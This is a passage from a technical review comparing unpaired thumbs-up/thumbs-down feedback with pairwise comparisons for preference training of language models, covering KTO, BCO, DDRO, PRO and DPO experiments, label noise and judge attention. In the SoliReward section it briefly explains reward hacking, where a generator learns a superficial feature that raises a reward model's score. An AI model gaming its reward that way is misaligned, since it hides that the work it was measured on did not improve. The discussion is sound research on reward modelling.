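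Their method, PRO, calculates that part over all responses. There are too many to list, so PRO treats all the unlabelled responses as one combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. Because each score belongs to a single response, a binary label can replace it, with +½ for a thumbs up and −½ for a thumbs down.

PRO's loss also reaches its minimum at a finite implied reward for each response. With the default settings for binary labels and the simplification that Guo and colleagues use in practice, that reward is about 0.85 for a thumbs-up response and about −0.85 for a thumbs-down response. The losses of KTO and BCO keep falling, though eventually very slowly, as good responses move further above the reference point and bad responses move further below it.

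DDRO trains the model to match the distribution of approved responses, whereas earlier methods train it to maximize reward. PRO keeps DPO's original objective but calculates it differently.

### What unpaired training can't recover

Guo and colleagues' result makes the missing information easier to identify. In the split version of the DPO loss, the labels matter only through each response's average chance of beating the others. Training therefore doesn't need a record of which response beat which, but it does need to know how each response compares with others to the same prompt. These comparison scores average zero for every prompt, because one response's win is another's loss.

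Unpaired binary labels don't account for how easy a question is. On an easy question where users approve 95% of answers, a below-average answer will usually get a thumbs up, and its label of +½ trains the model to give that answer more often even though its true score is negative. Subtracting the average label for that question would correct this, but chatbot users usually label only one answer per question. The density ratio corrects the average for a whole topic, but not for a question that is easier than others on that topic.

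Even with a perfect reference point, one label per response often isn't enough to tell which of two responses is better. In the logistic model, suppose one response is 3 above the approval threshold and another is 1 above it. Both get the same label 71% of the time. The better response gets the only thumbs up 26% of the time, and the worse one does 3% of the time. In a single pairwise comparison, a rater would choose the better response 88% of the time.

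A policy can still learn the difference from a large dataset. If clear explanations get a thumbs up 95% of the time and muddled ones 73% of the time, thousands of labels on unrelated questions will show the pattern, and the policy can apply it to new questions. Unpaired training therefore works best for qualities that recur across many prompts. It is weakest for details that matter for only one question, such as which of two proofs has a subtle gap, because labels on other questions give no information about them.

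None of the four methods estimates a user's personal approval threshold. KTO's z and BCO's δ are both computed only from the model's probabilities. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* also finds that reference points that depend on the batch can bias training, and proposes a modified loss to reduce that bias.

Datasets made by splitting comparisons avoid most of these difficulties. The good and bad responses come from identical prompts, so the density ratio is always 1. The labels match those a rater would give if the approval threshold always fell between the two responses.

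## Training experiments that compare the two

The claim that binary labels are enough to train a good model comes mainly from experiments that Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models with DPO on pairs of responses, and with KTO on the same pairs split into separate labels as described earlier. Both methods therefore used the same prompts, responses and judgements. They also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training update.

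### KTO against DPO

The first experiments used seven models from the older Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 billion to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the dataset's target answers for fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned first, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. DPO models without fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The Pythia models showed no significant difference between KTO and DPO.

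In models of up to 7 billion parameters, training on either kind of feedback gave almost no improvement over fine-tuning alone, so the ties between the two methods at those sizes are only weak evidence that they work equally well.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found a much larger gap when they trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, KTO scored 53.5 and DPO scored 40.0. When they gave KTO only one response per prompt, which halved the number of labels, it still scored 50.0.

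| Training | GSM8K (math) | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) | HumanEval (code) | TydiQA (questions in many languages) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

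The GSM8K scores in this comparison are all multiples of 0.5, as they would be on a test of 200 problems. With that many problems, the 13.5-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 3.5-point difference between the two KTO runs could easily be chance.

Most of KTO's advantage seems to come from its loss and not from the binary labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried KTO with log σ in place of σ, which makes its curve resemble DPO's. On the same binary labels, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5 and the BBH score from 52.6 to 43.2, close to DPO's results on both. Doubling the weight on good responses lowered the GSM8K score to 43.0. If such changes can remove most of the gap without changing the data, the gap is weak evidence about which data to collect.

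The experiments show that splitting comparisons into separate labels needn't hurt performance much. Even a simple reinforcement-learning baseline, which gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, matched DPO on six of the seven Pythia and Llama models.

### Training on fewer labels

Splitting each pair into one good and one bad response gives KTO two labels for every comparison DPO uses. To test whether KTO's results depended on the extra labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded increasing shares of the good responses before training Llama-7B. KTO still beat DPO with 90% of the good responses removed, which left it about 1.1 labels for each DPO comparison.

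They then trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations with human feedback. In GPT-4 evaluations, the DPO model's answers beat the reference answers 60.0% of the time. KTO reached 65.2% with all the responses and 63.1% with only one per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. If that reduction is measured from a full set of two labels per comparison, the smaller run had about 0.56 labels per comparison.

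Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly 4 points at 90% confidence, so GPT-4's judgments don't clearly separate the three models. Human judges saw a larger difference between DPO and the full KTO run. On 214 prompts, they preferred KTO's answer to the reference answer 72.9% of the time and DPO's answer to the reference 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant gap.

Taken literally, these results would put the break-even ratio at about 1 or lower, whereas the basic Gaussian model gives at least 2 for evenly matched responses. But the labels in these runs are recorded wins and losses from comparisons, even in the runs with one response per prompt.

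Training with KTO on only the good responses, with a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model, gave results similar to ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses. A developer with only thumbs-up feedback would probably gain little by using KTO instead.

### BCO and the problem of fair tuning

A later comparison was less favorable to KTO. For the 2025 version of their BCO paper, Jung and colleagues trained four newer Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara. They used the same pairs for all three methods, but split them into individually labeled responses for KTO and BCO and kept them paired for DPO. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

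GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. KTO did better than fine-tuning but worse than DPO in most cases, while BCO did about as well as DPO. BCO did better than DPO for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

All the methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on these datasets, which may have held KTO back. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate, and they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate Jung and colleagues used. Jung and colleagues observed that KTO stayed close to the reference model and attributed this to its reference point, which soon fell to zero and stayed there. The small updates from a low learning rate would also keep the model close. The reference point probably matters, because BCO without its reward shift also did worse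 than DPO at the same learning rate. The experiment doesn't show how well KTO would have done with better tuning.

Answer length also complicates the comparison. Jung and colleagues found that models with longer answers tended to have higher win rates. After training on Capybara, the smallest Llama model produced an average of 417 tokens with BCO, 387 with DPO and 323 with KTO. GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed to ignore length, but it may not have done so perfectly.

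### Thumbs made from five-level ratings

Jung and colleagues came closer to real thumbs feedback with HelpSteer2, a dataset whose prompts come mostly from conversations users had shared online. Paid annotators, not the users, had rated two responses to each prompt for helpfulness on a five-level scale from 0 to 4. Jung and colleagues counted a 4 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. For DPO, they treated the higher-rated response as the winner and left out ties.

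DPO used 7,221 pairs, while KTO and BCO used 14,442 binary labels for the same prompts and responses. BCO did better than DPO on all four models, and KTO did better than DPO only on the smaller ones.

About 39% of the labels were thumbs up. No pair could contain two thumbs up because tied pairs had been removed, so 77% of the pairs had one thumbs up and one thumbs down. In the other 23%, both responses got a thumbs down even though one had a higher rating. BCO did well even though its labels didn't show which response in these pairs was rated higher.

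But DPO may have been at a disadvantage too, since its "comparisons" came from ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that comparisons derived this way worked relatively poorly for training reward models. This may be because ratings miss some preferences. In their data, both responses had the same helpfulness rating in about 27% of tasks, yet annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of those cases, and DPO received none of those preferences.

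Jung and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to train two models that had already been through alignment training, and tested them on three chat benchmarks.

| Model | Further training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| | DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| | KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| | BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
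| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| | KTO | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| | BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO has the highest score in five of the six comparisons with DPO and KTO, but many of the gaps are small. The confidence intervals for Arena-Hard are about ±2 points, so those of BCO and DPO overlap for both models. None of the three methods improved the Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval 2.

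### Density ratio optimization

Higuchi and Suzuki tested DDRO, their density-ratio method, on the Pythia models and Llama-7B. They first compared it with KTO and BCO on binary labels derived from UltraFeedback. Each method used its authors' recommended learning rate, so this time KTO's was five times BCO's. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with a Llama model as the judge.

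| Model | KTO | BCO | DDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6% | 42.8% | 58.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1% | 49.3% | 57.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama-7B | 66.4% | 51.1% | 52.8% |

Higuchi and Suzuki write that KTO "slightly outperforms" DDRO on this benchmark, but its lead is 14 to 15 points. KTO also beats BCO by 9 to 31 points, whereas Jung and colleagues found that BCO beat KTO. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so the learning rate may not fully explain the reversal. The ranking of these methods clearly depends on the setup, so it would be unwise to choose between binary labels and comparisons based on one method's score.

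On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, KTO scored lowest for every model. The other benchmarks were not very informative because they were too hard for these models. The Pythia models solved only 2% to 3% of the GSM8K problems and got about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing among its four options.

A separate experiment compared DDRO with DPO on a paired version of UltraFeedback, in which the "chosen" response had the highest GPT-4 score of four responses and the "rejected" one was picked at random. DDRO trained on the same responses without the pairing, at the same learning rate, and its AlpacaEval win rates were 4 to 8 points higher than DPO's. Results were close on the other benchmarks. On GSM8K with Llama-7B, for example, DPO scored 10.08% and DDRO 10.01%, a difference of one problem. The experiment didn't include KTO or BCO, so it doesn't show how they compare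 with DPO.

### Experiments from 2026

Research on code is well suited to this comparison because the labels can be binary from the start. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), software tests determine whether each program passes or fails. KTO trains directly on these pass/fail labels, while DPO trains on pairs of one passing and one failing program from the same pool. In one set of seven scores, KTO was ahead on five and DPO on two, and no gap exceeded 1.2 percentage points.

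DPO and KTO performed almost equally, even though KTO can use more of the pool. If every program for a prompt passes, or every one fails, DPO can't form a pair, but KTO can still use the labels. The result is more informative about tasks with a clear pass mark than about people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a test suite applies the same standard to every program, whereas users have different approval thresholds.

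*Bathys* (2026) describes AI agents that search for information over many steps. Its developers built a single pool of training data from their agents' own search records and from contrasts between a stronger model's searches and poor ones, so the labels again did not come from users. KTO used the pool as separate good and bad examples, and DPO used it as pairs. With matched evaluation settings, KTO produced a stronger and more stable model than DPO, so the developers chose that model as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

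Researchers still commonly use the same training settings for both methods instead of tuning each one separately. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), for example, sets up DPO with 10,000 pairs and KTO with 20,000 labels, and uses the same model, optimizer and learning rate for both. A shared learning rate may suit one method better than the other, so such results may not be a fair test of the two.

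### Reward models trained on real ratings and comparisons

The experiments described so far collected judgements in one form and derived the other, but Wang and colleagues had annotators supply both. For each prompt, three to five people rated two responses on the five-level scale, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

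Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these data, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tuned the learning rate for each. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must identify the better of two responses. Its "Chat-Hard" category involves telling great answers from good ones.

| Feedback used for training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
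|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The ratings and the weighted comparisons were about equally useful, and combining them worked better than using either alone. A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1. The model trained on comparisons scored 1.2 points lower when the loss function ignored how strongly people preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the training method uses everything the annotators recorded.

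This finding doesn't carry over directly to thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback. Reducing a five-level rating to a thumbs up or down would lose most of its detail, much as recording only the winner of a comparison loses the strength of the preference. A fair comparison with winner-only data would need a reward model trained on the same ratings reduced to thumbs, and Wang and colleagues did not train one.

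Two features of the data also make the two kinds of feedback harder to compare. Annotators saw both responses while rating them, so the ratings were probably partly comparative. Wang and colleagues also dropped comparison tasks on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference. This removed about 30% of the tasks, and agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A cost comparison would have to include the labels they paid for and then discarded.

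Training a reward model on ratings lets a developer filter training data with a fixed cut-off, a practical advantage that the benchmark doesn't measure. The model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep their meaning from one prompt to the next. The scores of the best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and they make sense only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

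The training algorithm mattered far more than the feedback format. Wang and colleagues used their data to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which started with an Arena-Hard score of 55.7. The best DPO variant lowered the score to 52.9. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates new responses during training and the best reward model scores them, raised it from 55.7 to 85.0.

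### Images and video

Some developers of image and video generators have moved away from comparisons. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on five-level scores of single images and another on choices between two images, then used each to train an image generator. They report better texture and fewer flaws with the score-trained reward model. They attribute this to scores recording how good an image is, while choices record only which image is better.

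The researchers present the experiment as isolating the training method, since the images came from the same pool of generators and the two reward models had the same architecture. But the annotators followed different instructions. Those who gave scores assessed visual quality and realism, while those who compared images had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, then distortions, and only then texture and beauty. The prompts for the scored images also came from descriptions of high-quality portraits. A reward model trained on judgements of visual quality could well lead to better-looking images for that reason alone. The published evidence consists of sample images for three prompts, without label counts or costs.

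SoliReward, by Lian and colleagues, is the only one of these projects in which people gave true binary ratings of single items. Annotators marked 250,000 training videos as pass or fail on criteria such as physical plausibility. The developers then paired passing videos with failing ones, often from different prompts, and trained a reward model on the pairs with a modified Bradley–Terry loss.

They also paired passing videos with each other and trained the reward model to score them alike. Otherwise, the model might score some passing videos much higher because of a superficial feature, and a video generator trained on those scores could learn to produce that feature instead of better videos. This is a form of *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without improving what it is supposed to measure.

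Pairing across prompts creates an enormous number of pairs, but they contain no more information than the original verdicts. Such pairing also reintroduces the topic bias that BCO's density ratio tries to correct. If videos of gymnasts fail more often than videos of landscapes, the reward model can lower its loss by giving gymnast videos lower scores. Objective criteria reduce this bias, because a landscape video with impossible physics should fail too.

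On physical plausibility and distorted bodies, the reward model was right 78.5% of the time for videos like those in its training data and 80.1% for videos from other generators. The best existing reward models scored 67.4% and 71.6%. On whether a video matched its prompt, it scored 79.0% to their 54.9% for videos like those in its training data, but had no advantage for videos from other generators. The existing models had different training data and architectures, so the results show that a developer can build a good reward model from pass/fail labels, but not that comparisons by the same annotators would have produced a worse one.

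### How converted labels differ from real thumbs

The table shows where each experiment got its binary labels or ratings and what it kept the same for both formats. None of the experiments matched the two formats on the cost of collecting feedback.

| Study | Source of the single-response labels | Same for both formats | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Winners and losers of comparisons | Prompts, responses, judgements, learning rate | Loss; fewer labels in some KTO runs |
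| Jung and colleagues, paired data | Winners and losers of comparisons | Prompts, responses, judgements, learning rate | Loss |
| Jung and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Five-level ratings, with a cut-off | Prompts, responses, ratings, learning rate | Loss |
| Higuchi and Suzuki, DDRO and DPO | GPT-4 scores, turned into pairs and then split | Prompts, responses, judgements, learning rate | Loss |
| *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* | Software tests | Pool of programs, test results | Loss; KTO can use unpaired programs |
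| *Bathys* | Search records and contrasts between models | Source pool, evaluation | Loss; single examples or pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Five-level ratings from people | Prompts, responses, starting model | Loss; separately tuned learning rates |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen-Image | Five-level scores from people | Image generators, reward model architecture | Prompts, instructions, loss |
| Lian and colleagues | Pass/fail verdicts from people | No matched model trained on comparisons | Data and architecture of rival models |

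The main weakness of this evidence is that hardly any of the "thumbs" are a person's verdict on a single response. Labels made by splitting a comparison always give one response a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down, whereas real thumbs often rate both the same. In the earlier example, where the two responses lie 3 and 1 above the approval threshold, real thumbs would differ on only about 290 of 1,000 pairs. Splitting 1,000 comparisons gives differing labels for all 1,000 pairs. Those labels are as accurate as the real thumbs that differ, because differing thumbs favor the better response exactly as often as a direct comparison does.

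Converted labels also hide the variation in people's standards. A strict user can give an answer a thumbs-down and a lenient user a thumbs-up, but if both prefer it to the alternative, conversion labels it good for both. The HelpSteer2 experiment has a real threshold, but the researchers chose it and applied it to everyone. UltraFeedback captures even less of this variation because a single AI model supplied all the scores.

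In a split dataset, the good and bad responses come from the same prompts, but chatbot users choose their own prompts and decide whether to react at all. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested an imbalance by discarding good responses at random, but users who leave no feedback may differ systematically from those who do. Their test also left more bad responses than good, the opposite of the imbalance in a popular chatbot's feedback.

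All this makes binary labels look better than they would be in practice, but two other features of the experiments make them look worse. Converting comparisons into binary labels marks some good answers as bad, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect a more careful conversion to give better results. More importantly, the experiments give binary methods at most about two labels per comparison. A company that can collect a hundred clicks for the price of one comparison would have far more data than any KTO or BCO run described here.

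Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary annotations. Until such data exist, results from split comparisons mainly show that a developer who already has comparisons can often train on them one response at a time without losing much.

### No curves for both formats

None of these experiments trained models on several amounts of data in both formats, which would be needed to measure a break-even ratio. One pair of runs wouldn't be enough, because the ratio might differ at a higher level of performance.

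Ethayarajh and colleagues came closest to measuring the break-even ratio of labels to pairs, by varying the number of labels for KTO while keeping DPO's dataset fixed. The number of labels seems to have hardly mattered over the range they tested. On OpenAssistant, removing 72% of the data lowered KTO's win rate by 2.1 points, less than the margin of error. DPO might also have done nearly as well with far fewer pairs, but they didn't report that test. When performance barely changes with the amount of data, almost any break-even ratio is consistent with the results. The ratio would be easier to measure with datasets small enough that adding labels still makes a clear difference.

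## How label noise and task difficulty change the result

The break-even formula accounts for the ordinary errors people make when they judge quality, but not for labels flipped because someone pressed the wrong button or mixed up two answers. These flips make both formats less informative, and they most affect labels that nearly always come out the same.

### Random flips

Suppose random mistakes reverse a share e of the labels. If the true chance of a thumbs up, or of a win for the first response, is q, the recorded chance becomes

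q′ = e + (1 − 2e)q

A change in reward now moves the recorded chance only 1 − 2e times as far. Information depends on the square of that movement, so a label on a near-even judgement retains about (1 − 2e)² of its information. When q is far from 50%, flips also make the labels more random, and the share of information that remains is (1 − 2e)² × q(1 − q) / (q′(1 − q′)). The table shows how many noisy labels are needed to match the information in clean labels at the same approval rate.

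| Labels flipped | Information kept, near-even judgement | Labels needed, near-even judgement | Labels needed at 95% approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 16% | 6.25 times | 29 times |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times | 127 times |

The last column is much worse because most of the rarer labels are flips. If users approve of 95% of 1,000 responses and 20% of the labels flip, the data contain 230 thumbs down, of which only 40 are genuine.

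Flipping both kinds of label at the same rate therefore doesn't change the break-even ratio when judgements are near even. But at 95% approval, with thresholds that vary as much as judgement errors, flipping 20% of both kinds raises the ratio from about 11 to about 42.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most human annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, is inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency is probably honest disagreement about responses of similar quality, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, so putting 25% into the formula would count that disagreement twice.

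With unlimited labels, randomly flipping them at a uniform rate below 50% doesn't change which response wins more often, but it shrinks the gap. A response that would win 95% of comparisons without noise still wins 77% after 20% of labels are flipped, but a Bradley–Terry model would estimate the difference in reward as 1.2 instead of 2.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a correction for DPO when the developer knows the flip rate, e. It multiplies the usual loss by 1 − e, subtracts e times the loss with the two responses swapped, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. This removes the bias but can't restore the lost information, and it fails at a flip rate of 50% because the divisor is zero.

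Finding the flipped labels and reversing them would be better, but it is often impossible to tell from a single label whether it was flipped. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) work out the best possible guess when the true reward difference d is known and a flip is as likely as not. That guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. The error is 5% when d is 3, 27% when d is 1 and 45% when d is 0.2. In the logistic model, the same formula holds for a thumbs label, with d as the distance from the threshold. For close calls, a developer would need more people to label the same item.

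### Close calls, extreme quality and hidden flaws

Some tasks are hard even for careful labelers because two answers may be almost equally good. If their rewards differ by 0.2, a judge picks the better one 55% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons to be right 95% of the time. With a difference of 0.4, it needs about 67. Halving the difference also roughly quadruples the number of thumbs labels needed, so closeness by itself barely changes the break-even ratio.

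Task difficulty changes how reliable each format looks. When two answers are close in quality, judges who must choose between them visibly disagree, while judges who give both a thumbs up seem to agree. Lian and colleagues attribute the noise in comparisons to such pairs.

Close pairs can still do more harm in training when they are labeled as comparisons. DPO raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's even if the choice between them was nearly random, whereas two thumbs up give no reason to favor either answer. Smaller errors can also make the reward model misrank a close pair. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that an estimation error reverses the ranking of two responses only if it is larger than the margin between them.

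Thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback, unlike pairwise comparison, does little to distinguish answers that are all far above or all far below the approval threshold, because nearly all of them get the same label. On a task so hard that almost every answer fails, a comparison can still show which of two failed proofs got further, if the judge can tell.

Xing separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where one answer is much worse but the flaw takes effort or expertise to find. In either case, if judges can't tell which answer is better and their votes split evenly, a Bradley–Terry model assigns the two answers similar rewards. Thumbs labels have a similar problem, because judges approve a wrong answer that looks right about as often as a correct one.

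Comparing two responses helps a judge spot hidden flaws only if the differences between them expose those flaws. If two answers to the same sum differ, the judge knows that at least one is wrong. But a judge may learn nothing from comparing two long proofs of the same theorem if they can't follow either one.

### Limited attention

In Xing's model, the log-odds that a judge picks response A over response B are

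default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

The default covers anything that sways a judge who hasn't examined the substance, such as length, format or the order of the answers. Suppose A is better by 2, but the judge's attention is only 0.2, so the difference in quality contributes 0.4. If B's more confident tone contributes 1 in B's favor, the judge picks B 65% of the time. Collecting more of these comparisons makes it more certain that B, the worse response, will win. Checking the model's fit won't reveal the error either. If tone adds a fixed bonus to each response and attention is constant, the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes perfectly, but its quality scores include the bonus.

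Uneven attention can make a reward model rank responses wrongly even when there is no default and most judges are right about every pair. In an example from the paper, A is the best of three responses and C the worst. Judges easily notice the difference between B and C but pay less attention to the other two pairs. With one set of values, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. After 100 comparisons of each pair, A has 120 wins and B has 128, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, and more votes in the same proportions won't change that.

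The paper's main limit on learning concerns the total information that attentive judging puts into the labels, and the number of labels matters only through that total. Suppose the true reward function is one of M equally likely candidates. Let d be the most that a single label can do to distinguish any two of them, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence, and let D be the sum of d over all labels. Then any method picks the wrong candidate with probability at least

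1 − (D + log 2) / log M

For small differences, d shrinks with the square of attention. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and a label can separate any two of them no better than it separates a reward difference of 0.2 from one of −0.2. To reduce the error to 5%, a developer needs at least 296 labels at full attention, 1,180 at half attention and about 29,500 at one-tenth. These minimums hold even if the developer chooses each question based on earlier answers, and the real numbers could be much higher.

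The bound holds whether or not the labels are comparisons, so it also applies to thumbs-up/thumbs-down labels. If a judge who spends twice as long is twice as attentive, each label costs twice as much but carries about four times the information, so the cheaper label would give a developer less information for the money. Whether attention grows in proportion to time is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by task.

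Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. If a single scale of quality explained the votes, A's lead over C in log-odds would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The part of the log-odds that didn't fit this rule was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise (p = 0.008). The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging quality may take the most attention.

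This is suggestive at best, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern, as Xing acknowledges. The single scale also described the votes well, losing only about 0.003 bits per comparison. But the test can't detect the more worrying problem, where voters default to confident or lengthy answers and their votes look like judgements of quality, because a bias they share wouldn't break the rule.

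### How KTO handles labels that contradict the policy

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO suits noisy data, for two theoretical reasons. The first is that KTO makes only tiny updates for examples far from the reference point. They prove that an example's effect on training tends to zero as its implied reward becomes extreme, provided that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. So if a user accidentally gives a thumbs down to an answer that the policy already strongly favors, that label changes the model very little.

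KTO's protection against wrong labels takes time to develop. KTO makes its largest updates when an example's implied reward is zero, and all implied rewards are zero at the start of training. An accidental thumbs down on a good answer therefore has its full effect until other examples have trained the policy to treat such answers as good. KTO can also underfit by ignoring correct but difficult examples. To limit this, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

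By contrast, DPO updates more strongly the more a label contradicts the policy. When the label contradicts the policy by an implied reward difference of 5, the update has 99% of its maximum strength. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, for DPO and four of its variants, the influence of a pair with a flipped label never falls to zero, however strongly the label contradicts the policy.

The difference comes from the loss, not the feedback format. BCO trains on binary labels but weights examples that the policy gets badly wrong as heavily as DPO does. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* counts that as an advantage, since those examples keep providing a useful gradient. Conversely, Fujisawa and colleagues built a paired method, Hölder-DPO, that multiplies the influence of a pair by σ(g)^γ, where g is the policy's implied reward difference in favor of the labelled winner. With γ = 1, the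 resulting curve is the same as KTO's. A developer can therefore get this protection against noisy labels while using pairwise comparisons.

### When people contradict one another

The other argument for KTO concerns real disagreement. Suppose a majority p of people prefer response A to response B, and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the best policy under DPO's loss still gives B more often than A if

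p^(1/β) × π_ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(B)

where π_ref is the probability of each response under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and a 60–40 split, this happens only if the reference model is about 58 times as likely to give B as A. With a 51–49 split, 1.5 times is enough.

KTO's update, by contrast, always makes A more likely relative to B. The proof assumes that good and bad examples have equal weight, that A and B are the only possible responses, and that the reference point stays fixed during the update.

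The theorem is less damaging to DPO than it sounds, because it compares DPO's final result with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves towards the majority. If the reference model gives A 1% of the time, the 60–40 split raises that to 37% under DPO. The figure stays below half because DPO also penalises moving away from the reference model.

Under the same assumptions, KTO's loss keeps falling as the model's probability of giving answer A approaches 100%, even if only 51% of people prefer A. This helps when the minority labels are mistakes, but it suppresses a legitimate preference when they aren't. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. The proof also gets its labels by splitting each comparison into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. If most users would approve of both answers, training on real thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback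 would make both more likely.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO when feedback is already binary, especially if one label is much more common than the other. When the data are pairwise comparisons, it says DPO should do better if they contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO should do better otherwise. The paper attributes KTO's good results to noise in public datasets, including UltraFeedback, but doesn't test this by varying the noise.

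Later results make that explanation doubtful. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared KTO with DPO on four models without adding noise. KTO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.3 to 8.7 points lower than DPO's for all four, though KTO scored higher on Arena-Hard for one, Mistral-7B. The Mistral model's training data came from UltraFeedback, so noise in that dataset doesn't reliably give KTO the advantage.

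### Experiments that add noise

Researchers usually test noise by reversing a random share of the labels in a preference dataset. Luo and colleagues did this while fine-tuning a language model and found that DPO's quality fell steadily as more labels were flipped. Their own method estimates how reliable each comparison is and can reverse labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. Its win rate didn't fall as flips increased from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of DPO trained on clean labels, which means much of DPO's decline was avoidable.

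Flipped labels hurt DPO much more in some earlier experiments than in others. In *ROPO* (2024), flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4 points. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered it only from 83.0% to 79.6%. Training length may be one reason for the difference. *ROPO* reports that DPO generally got worse in the second and third passes over noisy data, which would be expected if the model had begun to memorize wrong labels.

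Which comparisons are mislabeled matters as much as how many. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated comparisons favored the lower-reward response, but the scaling trend found with perfect labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. If errors had been equally likely on every pair, the formula above would imply a ninefold loss of information. But the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, which puts most errors on pairs with similar rewards, where they do less damage.

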